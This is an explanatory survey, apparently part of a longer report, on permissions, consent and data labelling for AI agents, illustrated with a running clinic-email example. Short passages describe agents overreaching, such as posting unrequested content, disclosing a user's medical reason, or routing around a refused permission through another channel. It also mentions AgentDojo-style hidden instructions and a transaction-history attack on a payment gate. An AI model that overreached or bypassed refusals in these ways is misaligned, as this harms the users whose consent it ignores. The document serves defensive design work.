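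It is debatable whether an action is still overreach once the user has approved it. Someone who clicks "Allow" on a call to the airport may want the call, in which case the click is new consent. Among people asked to approve each action, 88% allowed that call and only 21% allowed a public post saying that the user was travelling, so they were not clicking at random. But the permission design also affected people's answers. Of the people with standing rules who saw a prompt for the public post, 48% allowed it. That figure leaves out those who had chosen "never" and so saw no prompt, which would raise it, but the standing-rules group as a whole still let through 60% of all overreach.

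These rules gave weak protection mainly because people avoided deciding. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, 133 followed a person's approval. The comparison is limited because Yan recruited extra participants only for the standing-rules group and nobody's real money or messages were at stake. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between standing rules and approving every action remained statistically significant.

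Standing rules are probably most useful for the few things a person is sure about. But software still has to recognise which tools a rule covers. In a separate test with simulated rules, Yan's classifier let through 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have stopped.

Eighteen prompts are too few to test for approval fatigue, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes as users no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Evidence from longer use comes mostly from programmers. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, which some people prefer to answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, the prompt did not show what the action would do. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.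 These reports cannot show how often automatic approval causes harm, because people rarely report sessions that went well.

The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit, which is a problem for any system that learns preferences from past clicks. Refusals are also easy to misread. An agent that is denied one permission often looks for another route, but the user may have objected to the action itself. If she refuses to let the assistant send an email to her team lead, for instance, it should not send the same text through the office chat.

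*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* summarises Anthropic's measurements, in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted agents more often. Interrupting works better for a long coding task than for an email, which has usually been sent by the time anyone objects. Reading an approval prompt carefully helps only if it contains what the user needs to know. For example, a request to list this week's calendar entries would not show that one of them concerns a friend's hospital visit.

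### Deriving the permission from the task

If software could work out the permission from the request, the user would not have to predict her preferences or answer every prompt. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes converting plain instructions into structured permissions that a person can review. For the clinic email, such a permission might read:

```text
ACTION      email.send, once
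RECIPIENT   team.lead@example.com
CONTENT     arrival time, based on the slot the clinic confirms
EXPIRES     Thursday 9:00
```

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys several methods of deciding what an agent may do for a given task. El Helou and colleagues issue tokens with the scopes whose meaning best matches the task. The MiniScope system selects permissions that cover the agent's proposed plan. Another system, Conseca, derives a policy from context that the developer has marked as trusted, so an instruction hidden in an incoming email cannot widen the policy.

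Each method can still grant too much. The best-matching scope for "tell my team lead" may be "send mail", which is as broad as before. Permissions based on the agent's plan include any mistakes in the plan, so if the assistant plans to explain the absence, the permissions will cover the explanation. Checking whether an action helps with the task has a similar weakness, as Zhou and Zhang observe, because an action can be relevant without being authorized. A medical reason is relevant to a message about lateness whether or not she wants to share it.

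Enforcing a narrow permission is easier than deriving one from a user's request. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tested tokens that list the permitted actions and resources for each task. One version, which also tied each token to a secret key, passed all eight of its planned tests, including attempts to exceed the permission or use a stolen token. But the researchers wrote the permissions themselves and don't claim that software could infer them from a request. Yan's model offers some evidence that it could, though an unrequested lounge pass is easier to detect than an extra clause in an email the user requested.

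### Withdrawing consent after the data has moved

Suppose she writes "don't mention the physio" while the email is waiting in a queue. A gate that checked the email when the assistant proposed it would already have let it through. A second check immediately before sending would catch the change. Zhou and Zhang give similar cases, in which a delegated agent continues after the plan has changed, or a stored copy outlasts the permission to read the original.

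Under Article 7 of the GDPR, her withdrawal of consent does not make the sending unlawful if the email has already gone. The assistant must still stop any further use that depends on that consent. It may hold the same fact in its memory, its logs and a summary it wrote for another task. Disconnecting her email account blocks new requests but does not delete these copies. The ICO expects complex data flows to make removal harder, and the AEPD says that developers must design an agent's memory from the start so that people can have their data erased.

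Withdrawing permission is even more complicated when people share an agent. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that treats permissions as links in a graph and lets a shared agent keep its access as long as at least one independent chain of authorisation remains. This is sensible for a calendar agent that two colleagues use, since one leaving should not cut off the other. But the agent should lose access to the data of the colleague who left, so the system has to track whose data each link covers.

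### One agent passing work to another

The assistant might hand the booking to a separate agent that the clinic runs. Security researchers generally want permissions to narrow at every such step, a property called attenuation. If $S$ is the set of actions each party may take on the user's behalf, then

$$S_{\text{user}}\supseteq S_{\text{assistant}}\supseteq S_{\text{booking agent}}$$

Some tokens enforce this cryptographically, so an agent can pass on less authority than it has but never more. Ibrahim and Li also attach conditions to each delegation, such as an expiry time or a requirement to run on secure hardware, and check the whole chain of delegations whenever an agent acts.

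Without such checks, an agent may run into what security engineers call the confused deputy problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an intermediary acting with authority that the original requester may not have. The clinic's agent can presumably open every patient's appointments, so it must check whose appointments the assistant may see. An authorised call may also return something that no one's permission mentioned, such as a link that lets anyone who has it cancel the appointment. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) argues that such a new resource needs a separate authorisation decision before the agent may use it.

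Attenuation limits what the booking agent may do but not what the assistant tells it. The assistant could still send the user's full medical history to a booking agent with very narrow permissions. Kochar and colleagues trace this problem through a trip booking, in which the user's name and travel dates reach a travel agent, a hotel agent and a booking system. A browser can attach the user's privacy preference to every web request it sends, but in a chain of agents, the user typically knows only the first one.

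Kochar and colleagues built eight prototypes to explore how agent protocols could carry preferences along the chain. The prototypes show that the engineering is feasible, but not that companies would comply. Do Not Track, an earlier browser signal, relied on voluntary compliance and failed.

### People who never agreed to anything

A user's calendar may list a friend's hospital visit, though the friend has not agreed to let an AI system read about it. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) defines a delegation right as an account holder's revocable authority to let software use privileges that the account holder already has. The user's privileges include seeing the calendar entry, but not consenting on the friend's behalf. The definition also does not protect an agent that exposes other people's data outside the authorised task.

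Requiring consent from everyone mentioned would make most calendars and inboxes unusable. The law doesn't require this, because consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal information. Organisations still have duties to people they have never dealt with. The ICO warns of "invisible processing", in which people cannot exercise their rights because they do not know that anyone is using their information. The requirements are stricter for health information, which probably includes the hospital visit.

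A reasonable rule would let the assistant read the entry to find a free time, but not repeat or keep its contents. The logs need a similar limit because, as the AEPD notes, they can accumulate data about third parties unconnected to the task. If the assistant's trace stores the full calendar result, the record of her friend's visit stays there long after the booking.

### Can an agent consent for its user?

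The clinic's website may show a cookie notice that the assistant has to answer before it can book. In *Innovation opportunities*, the ICO welcomes the idea of agents that compare such notices with their users' preferences. In a survey the ICO commissioned, two in five UK adults said they never read cookie policies or settings, so an agent could easily be more careful than its user. The ICO leaves open whether an agent's click on "Accept" would be valid consent.

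In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new Article 88b of the GDPR. It would have required websites to let people give or refuse consent by automated means and to respect their choices, according to PPC Land's *EU Council drops cookie signal after Google lobbying*. The EU's data protection bodies, EDPB and EDPS (2026), strongly supported the aim of reducing consent fatigue, and the consumer organisation BEUC (2026) welcomed the proposal.

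Business groups objected, in a joint position published by the Polish employers' confederation Lewiatan (2026), that a preset signal could refuse consent across many websites but could hardly give valid consent, because the GDPR requires consent to be specific and informed. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, worried that regulators would let signals refuse consent but not give it, and asked for signals that can do both.

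EU governments left the duty out of their negotiating position, announced on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), so the article could still return. California already gives automated refusals legal force. Kochar and colleagues report that its rules let people opt out of the sale and sharing of their data through a browser signal called Global Privacy Control, which every browser must offer from 2027.

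The philosophical case for letting an agent act for a user is stronger when the agent uses a service than when it gives consent. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, draw on a tradition that includes Hobbes and Locke to argue that an authorised delegate can exercise someone's entitlement without having its own. A person who may use a website should therefore ordinarily be able to use it through an agent. But Pattison and colleagues read a US court's preliminary injunction in *Amazon v. Perplexity* as a move towards requiring permission from both the user and the platform.

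An agent can book an appointment for a user with the same result as if she had booked it herself, but consent under the GDPR has to indicate her own wishes. Its validity therefore depends on what she knows and wants as well as on the click. If she has told the agent to refuse all optional cookies, it passes on her decision when it does so. If it accepts tracking because that was the fastest way to the booking form, it has made the decision itself, and the click is poor evidence of her wishes. Until the law is clearer, an agent should refuse optional data uses by default and ask before accepting any, because the user can usually reverse a mistaken refusal but may not be able to retrieve data released by a mistaken acceptance.

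### Does "tell my team lead" cover the reason?

Her request can be read in two ways. On a broad reading, it allows the assistant to say why she will be late. People who ask a colleague to pass on such a message often expect the colleague to explain, and she did not ask for secrecy. On a narrow reading, she mentioned her back so that the assistant could book the right treatment, and the message was only that she would be late.

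The law favours the narrow reading. When an organisation relies on consent to use health data, the consent must be explicit, and consent inferred from what she did not say is hardly explicit. The company running the assistant would struggle to defend the disclosure on the basis of her consent, even if most people would have read her request broadly.

The OAuth scope would allow the email with or without the reason. An approval prompt would let her remove the reason if she read the whole sentence. The structured permission above would exclude the reason, but only because its content line is already based on the narrow reading.

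The assistant can avoid most of this difficulty by sending only the arrival time, which both readings permit and which needs no extra prompt. If her team lead asks why, the assistant can pass the question on to her and let her decide whether to answer.

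## Labelling data, tools and sensors in the policy's vocabulary

A gate can keep the medical reason out of the clinic email only if it can distinguish a medical fact from an arrival time. Something has to label a piece of text with a data category, the policy's name for a kind of data, before a rule about health data can apply to it. A team from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research built a system that did this for millions of lines of code at Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Saikat Guha, one of the system's designers, called it the first automated privacy check on the production code of a system of that size, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon, Microsoft Research Automate Privacy Compliance for Big Data Systems* (2014).

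### Legalease: writing the clause

*Bootstrapping Privacy Compliance in Big Data Systems*, by Sen, Guha and colleagues, describes how large companies usually checked that they were following their privacy policies. Lawyers wrote the policy, and "privacy champions" in each product group interpreted it for their product. Developers wrote the code, and auditors later asked them whether they had complied. Each step could take weeks. A policy might mention an "IP address", the number that identifies a device on the internet, while thousands of data stores held information derived from IP addresses under other names.

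The researchers replaced many of these meetings with Legalease, a language for writing policy clauses, and Grok, an inventory that labels the company's data with the terms those clauses use.

A Legalease policy consists of ALLOW and DENY clauses, and each clause can have exceptions of the opposite kind. A clause can refer to the type of data, the purpose of use, the place of storage and the role of the person with access. If the author leaves one of these out, the clause applies to all its values. The promise "full IP address will not be used for advertising" becomes:

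```text
1  DENY   DataType IPAddress
2         UseForPurpose Advertising
3  EXCEPT
4    ALLOW  DataType IPAddress:Truncated
```

Line 1 alone would ban every use of an IP address. Line 2 limits the ban to advertising, as the English sentence does. Lines 3 and 4 let advertising programs use a truncated address, which lacks its last part but still gives a rough location.

The values of each attribute form a lattice, a hierarchy in which a rule about one value also covers everything below it. An IP address sits below both "unique identifier" and "location". A suffix such as `:Truncated`, `:Encrypted` or `:Expired` records what has happened to the data. For data types $t$ and $t'$ with states $s$ and $s'$, the order is

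$$t{:}s\le t'{:}s'\quad\text{if and only if}\quad t\le t'\ \text{and}\ s\le s'$$

A truncated IP address is therefore still a kind of IP address, and the ban would cover it without the exception in line 4.

The policy in the researchers' example goes on to permit the use of IP addresses for detecting abuse, provided that nobody combines them with account information:

```text
5    ALLOW  DataType IPAddress
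6           UseForPurpose AbuseDetect
7    EXCEPT
8      DENY   DataType IPAddress, AccountInfo
```

Line 8 applies only to a program that receives both kinds of data. When clauses conflict, the more deeply nested one takes precedence, and the researchers proved that every program gets exactly one verdict. The verdict also depends on the hierarchy of purposes. If abuse detection did not overlap with advertising in that hierarchy, line 2 would leave it outside the ban, and the restriction in line 8 would never take effect.

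Twelve Microsoft employees, mostly privacy champions with little coding experience, tested the language. They spent an average of 2.4 minutes reading a one-page introduction and 14.3 minutes encoding nine policy clauses, and averaged 4.65 out of 5 for correctness. This is encouraging, though the group was small. Participants chose from supplied data types, so the test did not show whether they could design the vocabulary themselves.

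### Grok: labelling the data

Grok represents Bing's data processing as a graph. Its nodes are columns of data, steps in programs and the people or machines with access, and an edge connects two nodes when data moves between them. It labels the nodes in four stages:

1. Logs show who ran each program and which files it used. This settles storage and role with high confidence. Grok guesses a program's purpose from the team of the person who ran it, with low confidence.
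2. Patterns match the names of columns and variables. `ClientIP` gets the label `IPAddress`, again with low confidence.
3. Labels spread along the edges. If a program passes `ClientIP` through a function called `Encrypt`, the output gets the label `IPAddress:Encrypted`.
4. Developers confirm or correct the labels that affect the most other nodes.

When labels spread, a low-confidence label never replaces a high-confidence one. If two labels have equal confidence, Grok takes their join, the lowest point in the lattice that covers both.

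The team went through about 150,000 column and variable names, and one person then spent a week writing the name patterns. Most of that work was handling exceptions. For example, the pattern for email addresses also matched `emailResponseRate`, which holds a number, and `entityEmail`, which holds the public addresses of businesses. The final list had about 40 general patterns, 400 exact names and 2,500 names to exclude. The researchers then asked 12 teams of developers to check an average of 18 nodes each. Because labels spread through the graph, those answers were enough to give 60% of it high-confidence labels.

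| Measure | Bing system |
|---|---|
| Programs run per day | 77,000 |
| Lines of code processed per day | 1.1 million, of which 21% changed daily |
| Files | 32 million |
| Time to build the daily graph | 20 minutes |
| Time to label and check four weeks of data | 10 minutes |
| People who set it up | 5 |

The output was a list of possible violations for auditors, with the most certain first. Sen and colleagues could not measure how many violations the system missed, because nobody knew the true labels for the whole graph. Grok could not detect sensitive facts that someone might infer from harmless data, unless a person had labelled them.

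### What an agent lacks

Bing's programs were unusually easy to track because their languages had no global state (data that any part of a program can read or change) and no loops that depended on the data. A function could use only the columns it received. When a program selected rows by some condition, Grok also counted the columns in that condition as inputs. It could therefore assume that every input to a function affected every output, without the labels spreading to everything.

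A language model's context works much like global state. Once a calendar entry is in the context, it can affect any later sentence or choice of tool, and no program code shows whether it did. Bing's data also sat in columns with fairly stable names, so patterns that took a week to write stayed useful every day afterwards. But an agent puts much of its data in fields called `body` or `notes`, whose contents change with every call. Developers can't confirm in advance what a sentence will contain, because the model hasn't written it yet.

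Some of the method still works for agents. A developer can give each label a confidence level and focus human review on the tools that handle the most sensitive data. Legalease also separates policy from labels, so a lawyer can change a clause without touching the code that recognises health data.

### Where an agent's labels come from

Field names are the easiest source of labels. A clinic's `phone` field almost certainly holds a telephone number, so a developer can label it once. For free text, the gate needs a classifier, a program that assigns text to categories.

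In *Addressing Labelled Data Scarcity*, Cory and Küpper (2026) tested how well a language model could classify outgoing web requests. The model first listed the kinds of personal data in a request and then extracted the values. The researchers could switch to a different set of categories without retraining the model. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of assigned labels that were correct with the share of true labels found. A perfect score is 1.

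| Set of categories | F1 for naming the kinds of data | F1 for extracting the exact values |
|---|---|---|
| General personal data, such as names and phone numbers | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Data from health apps, such as weight | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Google Play's privacy disclosures | 0.92 | 0.80 |

Results were weakest for the categories written for a policy, which are the kind a gate needs. "Health information" has no common format, unlike a telephone number. The requests were synthetic, and real ones are messier. Having the model review its own labels did not consistently improve them. The test needed a very large model on four high-end processors, so the researchers suggest using such models to produce training data for smaller, faster classifiers.

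A poor classifier can undermine the checks that rely on its labels. In C-Trace's noise test, missing a tenth of the labels let through up to 12% of violations. Classifiers also struggle when the vocabulary has no category for the data they find. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) used a language model to sort plain-language descriptions of the data that ChatGPT add-ons collected. The model put 35% of the descriptions under "other", and human reviewers then settled on seven new categories and 66 new data types.

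Tool descriptions could supply labels directly, but the current standard doesn't provide for this. The Model Context Protocol's post on tool annotations (2026) lists four hints about behaviour: whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside systems. None gives the category of data a tool handles. GitHub and OpenAI staff co-wrote a draft that would add sensitivity labels, but it was not on the protocol's list of accepted and final proposals in late November 2026. An organisation that runs both the server and the application can put its own labels in a tool's metadata field, but other companies' applications will ignore them.

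Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, propose making such labels compulsory. Their example closely resembles the clinic email. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the agent moves a work meeting to make room, then reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues. Under their proposal, the calendar server would tag the event's title as private, and a gate would keep private data out of emails to people not attending the event. A tag for personal data could also be "unsure", in which case the gate would ask the user. They checked a formal model of this design by searching all short sequences of events, and found leaks without the policies but none with them. However, they assumed the tags were correct.

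Someone still has to produce those tags for each event, because a single label on `calendar.list_events` would apply equally to a team meeting and a hospital visit. The group working on the protocol's annotations plans to discuss whether servers should label tool results as well as tools.

### Labels on text that a model has rewritten

After the data has its first labels, software has to carry them along as the agent combines and rewrites it. Information-flow control, a long-established security method, does this by giving each output the combined labels of its inputs:

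$$\ell(\text{output})=\ell(\text{input}_1)\sqcup\dots\sqcup\ell(\text{input}_n)$$

Here $\ell$ is a label and $\sqcup$ is the join, as in Grok. For language models, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the spread of labels an open problem, because software can currently only treat every input as having influenced the output. Labels therefore accumulate until the gate blocks almost everything, a problem researchers call label creep. Once the assistant has read about the friend's hospital visit, its next message carries the label "friend's health" even if the message is just "Booked".

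Better tracking can remove some of these labels. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much attention a model gives each input as it writes. In a standard language model, only attention moves information between positions in the text. But the researchers proved that a model may attend heavily to an input without using it, and that an input that gets very little attention may still decide the output. Their tool therefore learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate real use. When set to miss about 1% of real flows, it removed 44% to 66% of false ones. The 1% is an average over calls similar to those used to calibrate the tool, so the miss rate could be higher for unusual requests.

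In their sample of open-source programs, only 12–14% of inputs had no effect on the model's output. Most labels in such calls are therefore correct, and even perfect tracking would leave them in place. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from simulated groups of agents, without running a language model. Labels spread less when agents communicated directly instead of through a coordinator, and when one agent held all the sensitive tools. No arrangement stopped the spread, so someone must decide when to deliberately remove a label, a step security researchers call declassification.

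Another option is to keep data out of the planning model's context. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes systems that store a tool's result in a variable whose contents the planning model does not see. The assistant could pass the calendar to a second model, which has no tools, and ask it for a free slot. Some of these systems let the planning model read the contents if it needs to, but its context then takes on the data's label.

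A developer might instead label an output only when it repeats words from a sensitive source. This avoids label creep but misses many disclosures. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) sorts what a model does with its input into levels, from copying it word for word, through rewriting and summarising, to extracting a single decision or score. A word search reliably finds only copying. If the clinic email had said "after treatment for her back", a search for "physiotherapy" would have missed it.

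*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds two harder cases. Data may influence which tool the agent calls without appearing in the call, and it may return from the agent's memory in a later session, after its original label is gone. The paper's system reconstructs these paths from a log after the run. It compares meanings instead of words, and tests whether the agent would still have made a call without a given source. On the researchers' own set of 400 scenarios, it scored an F1 of 0.93, against 0.52 for an earlier system. However, Xu and colleagues found that removing a source is an unreliable test when the same fact appears twice. If both the chat and the calendar mention her back, deleting only one doesn't change the agent's call, so neither source seems to have influenced it.

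### Requests that disclose by being made

Labels on tool results don't stop an agent's requests from revealing information. In *Shadow Data in Tool Calls*, a talk at the USENIX privacy engineering conference, Shabista, Gupta and Raunak (2026) describe an agent running on the user's own device that is asked about the weather at the user's doctor's office. It sends the office's exact coordinates to a weather service. The service needs only the district, and the exact location gives it a clue that someone is going to the doctor. The speakers report that most tool calls from their prototype smart-home agent leaked personal or sensitive details in this way, though the results are preliminary and they give no figures. Their remedy is a program that makes requests less specific before they leave the device.

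The label on such a request should reflect what the recipient can infer. A pattern matcher would label a field called `latitude` as location data. To label it as possible health data too, the gate would have to compare the coordinates with a map of clinics. Cory and Küpper's classifier does not do this, because it labels only values that appear explicitly in a request.

Some agents save time by guessing which tools they will need and calling them before deciding what to do, so they also send requests that turn out to be unnecessary. *Ghost Tool Calls* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks about the penalty for ending a lease early. The agent searches for tenancy law, available apartments, eviction law and personal loan rates. It uses only the tenancy law results, but the other services have already logged queries suggesting that the user faces eviction and needs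 money, which the user never said.

The researchers call these abandoned requests ghost calls. If $S$ is everything the agent sent and $C$ is what it would have sent without guessing, then an observer $i$ learns the extra information

$$\Delta_i=O_i(S)\setminus O_i(C)$$

where $O_i$ is the part of a trace that the observer can see and $\setminus$ means "without". This includes a call's arguments, its destination, and details such as its timing. A search in a hospital's cancer collection is revealing even if the query is empty.

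To measure the leak, researchers gave a language model the record that an outside service would have and asked it to pick the user's sensitive topic from a list. In 30 tasks with fixed plans, the model picked correctly 44% of the time when the agent made only the calls it needed and 97% when the agent also made speculative "ghost calls". Cleaning the record afterwards made no difference, and neither did limiting ghost calls to tools that only read data, because a search only reads data but still reveals the query. Rewording the arguments in general terms before sending them cut the success rate from 97% to 53%, and sending the ghost calls to a local substitute cut it to 42%.

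In a larger test, a filter that searched free text for personal data did no better than no filter, because the revealing words were in structured fields and web addresses. The prototype's own labeller was also weak, with an F1 of only 0.10 for argument sensitivity when compared with a stronger model's labels. Mohammadi and colleagues used the same labeller for every method, so their ranking of the methods is more reliable than any estimate of how much a real system would leak.

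In their tests, guessing ahead cut the median waiting time by 5% with one tool and 12% with several. That seems a small gain when a request is about someone's health. An assistant that reads "my back is bad again" and immediately looks up painkillers and sick-leave rules has told two services something the user may not have been thinking about. A developer could turn off guessing for any tool whose arguments might contain health or financial data.

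### Microphones, cameras and location

Sensors are difficult to label because a reading may acquire its meaning only later, and often concerns people who are not using the device. These examples show what a label with only the sensor's name would omit:

| Sensor | Obvious label | What it may also reveal | Who else it may cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location on a phone | Coordinates | A visit to a clinic | A companion |
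| Camera in smart glasses | Images | A letter on a desk | Everyone in view |
| Route log and microphone in a car | Journeys and audio | Weekly trips for treatment | Passengers |
| Microphone in a home speaker | Audio | A persistent cough | Family and visitors |

A useful sensor label needs to state the data type, whom the data is about, and how detailed it is. Legalease's suffixes can express the level of detail, as in `Location:Exact` and the less precise `Location:District`. Labelling whom the data is about is harder, because the people a microphone will record aren't known in advance. A cautious gate would treat audio from a shared room as being about several people until there is evidence otherwise.

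Permission prompts usually refer to the sensor, as in "allow access to the microphone". People's expectations seem to depend more on what the data is about and how others use it. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider summarise interviews with seven college athletes whose teams track them with wearables and other monitoring systems. The athletes were more negative about sharing data on injuries than on sleep or nutrition. In interviews with high-school students, about half were uneasy with software that tracked their devices or behaviour, though most accepted the collection of academic data. Neither group was large, and neither study tested prompts, but people could not express these distinctions by answering a single yes-or-no question about a sensor.

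Home devices add more recipients. A voice assistant for older adults, discussed at the same symposium, could pass information to relatives, paid carers and clinicians. Its designers limited personalisation to reduce the privacy risk. Many such devices began as consumer products, so a label like "voice command" may not show that a recording is now part of someone's care.

### The calendar and location, labelled

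The first call in the clinic example returned 14 calendar entries. Labelled one by one, they might look like this:

| Entry | Number | Subject | Data category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday's team meeting | 1 | User and colleagues | Work schedule |
| Other work meetings | 6 | User and colleagues | Work schedule |
| Appointment at the bank | 1 | User | Financial |
| Friend's hospital visit | 1 | Friend | Health |
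| Dinners with friends | 3 | User and friends | Social life |
| "Call Dr Lin" | 1 | User | Unsure: health or work |
| "Choir, St Mark's" | 1 | User | Leisure, possibly religion |

Only the first row matters for the booking. "Call Dr Lin" could refer to a physician or a colleague with a doctorate, and a classifier that must choose one will sometimes be wrong. Treating the entry as health data does little harm here because the task doesn't need the entry.

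The location call returned coordinates, which get the label `Location:Exact` with the user as the subject. If she is at home, they also reveal her home address. If the tool returned only a district, the label would be `Location:District`.

Suppose the gate now applies the strict rule for combining labels. The model has read all 14 entries, so the email to the team lead carries the labels "financial" and "friend's health". The gate blocks the email even if the body is only "She will be in at about 10:30". If the calendar tool returned just the busy times, those labels would never enter the context.

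One label would remain, because the arrival time depends on the clinic's slot. In *SPA* (2026), a system that carries labels through an agent's plan, a step that depends on confidential data inherits its restrictions. A similar rule here would label 10:30 as health data. To release it, someone has to write a declassification rule, which is another counts-as rule with an exception:

```text
L1   A time worked out from a clinic appointment
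     -> counts as health information

L1x  As L1, but the message gives only the time
     -> counts as working hours
```

L1x allows the short email and still blocks the one that mentions physiotherapy. That is reasonable for a single late arrival, but if she came in at 10:30 every Thursday for two months, her team lead could probably guess that she was having some kind of treatment, even though L1x had allowed every message.

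## Turning written policy into code that gates tool calls

So far, a person has had to write every rule for the clinic email by hand. That would be slow for a customer service agent whose policy runs to hundreds of lines, so several research teams have built software that uses a language model to translate a written policy into rules for a gate. The work usually has five steps:

1. Split the policy into single rules.
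2. Match each rule to the tools it governs and to facts that software can observe.
3. Write the rule in a formal language.
4. Check that the formal rule can work.
5. Apply it to each tool call before the call takes effect.

The second step includes choosing the counts-as rules, and many of the errors described below begin there.

### A rule that translates cleanly

Consider an invented rule for a car's voice assistant: "Before turning on the air conditioning, close any window that is more than 20% open." Each window has a sensor, and the assistant has tools for reading the sensors, closing a window and controlling the air conditioning. A formal version might read:

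```text
GUARDED CALL   set_air_conditioning(on)
BLOCK UNTIL    every window is at most 20% open
FACT FROM      get_window_positions
CLEARED BY     close_window
```

This rule needs almost no interpretation because "more than 20% open" refers to a sensor reading, so two people with the same reading would apply the rule the same way.

The translation still changes the rule slightly. The sentence requires the windows to be closed, but a gate can only act on calls the assistant makes. The formal version therefore blocks the air conditioning and relies on the assistant to close the windows. A rule such as "close the windows when it rains" would be harder to enforce, because an assistant that did nothing would make no call to block. The gate also needs a current reading of the windows, since a passenger may open one after the assistant has checked.

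### How NOMOS builds a rule

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a compiler that follows these five steps for customer service policies. One sentence in an airline's policy becomes this rule:

```text
ID          AIR-AUTO-FBD-03
TYPE        FORBIDDEN
TOOLS       update_reservation_flights
PREDICATE   cabin_is_basic_economy
CLAUSE      "Basic economy flights cannot be modified."
```

Each rule is either a FORBIDDEN rule, which blocks a call while its predicate is true, or a PRECONDITION rule, which blocks a call until its predicate is true. When a fact is missing, a PRECONDITION rule blocks the call, but a FORBIDDEN rule lets it through. For example, if the gate has no record that the user confirmed a booking, a PRECONDITION rule requiring confirmation blocks the booking. The compiler therefore defaults to PRECONDITION rules for clauses about confirmation and authorisation.

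A person, rather than the language model, first prepares a fixed vocabulary of 34 predicates for the three customer service domains studied. Each predicate comes with a small program that evaluates it, a list of the arguments it reads and a list of the tools that can change its value. For example, looking up a customer by email can change "not authenticated" from true to false.

The model then reads each clause and completes the phrase "block when…" with a condition from the vocabulary. Ordinary code works out whether the result is a prohibition or a precondition. In an earlier version, the model wrote rules freely, and some of them blocked exactly what the policy allowed. The model's output varies between runs, so the compiler runs it five times and keeps the rules that appear in most runs.

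### Rules that could never work

Many of the model's candidate rules looked reasonable but would have failed in use. The compiler finds these faulty rules by checking each one against the tools' schemas and the vocabulary's lists, without calling another model. The table shows how many it found.

| Fault | Airline (79 candidates) | Retail (53 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the tool that would satisfy the rule | 0 | 4 |
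| Requires confirmation for tools that only read data | 5 | 0 |
| Reads an argument that the tool does not have | 8 | 1 |
| Sets a condition that no tool could ever satisfy | 5 | 0 |
| Applies to every tool and cannot be narrowed | 11 | 2 |

One retail clause requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule blocking all tools until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have got past that point. The compiler repaired the rule by removing those two tools from the list of blocked tools.

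Ten airline rules and five retail rules remained after repairs, rejections and the merging of duplicates. To see what the checks contributed, Yu and colleagues ran the compiler without them on a separate set of candidates. Eight of the 14 resulting airline rules and three of the five retail rules could not function. A larger commercial model also made some of these mistakes, so a better model does not remove the need for the checks.

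The checks examine one rule at a time, so they miss cases where two rules each block the tool the other needs. They also cannot establish that a predicate means the same as the policy clause it implements.

### Which facts the gate accepts

When the agent proposes a call, the NOMOS gate uses only facts from the results of real tool calls and the user's own messages. The agent's statement that the user has approved a transfer has no effect, so an attacker who persuades the agent that approval exists gains nothing unless the user's messages contain that approval.

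NOMOS counts a user's "yes" as confirmation, whereas C-Trace accepts consent only from the application's own mechanism. To limit the risk, NOMOS lets each confirmation cover only one attempt. In one airline conversation, the user confirmed a booking, the booking tool rejected the request over a formatting error, and the agent tried again without asking. The gate blocked the second attempt, and the agent transferred the user to a human. The limit protects users from an agent that changes the details between attempts, but in this case it stopped a booking the user wanted.

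Tool results may also be less reliable than they look. The researchers' banking policy allows payments to anyone in the account's transaction history. An attacker might get into that history by sending the user a small payment. The researchers point out this weakness, but their tests could not cover it.

### Fewer violations, and what they cost

Yu and colleagues tested the gate on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service conversations, with a small open model as the agent. They counted violations using a separate set of hand-written rules, because the gate already enforced the compiled rules and checking against those would have shown few violations.

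| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data changes that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Runs that completed the task | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Runs that completed it without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

With the gate, the airline agent made 116 changes instead of 353 but completed at least as many tasks. This is plausible because a forbidden cancellation leaves the database in the wrong state, which the benchmark already counts as a failure, and blocking the cancellation gives the agent another chance to complete the task correctly.

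In retail, about half of the remaining violations were of two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule. Such failures are easy to overlook because a missing rule never blocks anything, and so never causes a complaint.

The downside was much greater on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker hides instructions in the emails, files and web pages that an agent reads. AgentDojo has no written policies, so the researchers wrote a one-page policy for each of its four settings. The main rule let the agent act only on recipients, links and files that the user had named, with an exception in banking for payees already in the transaction history.

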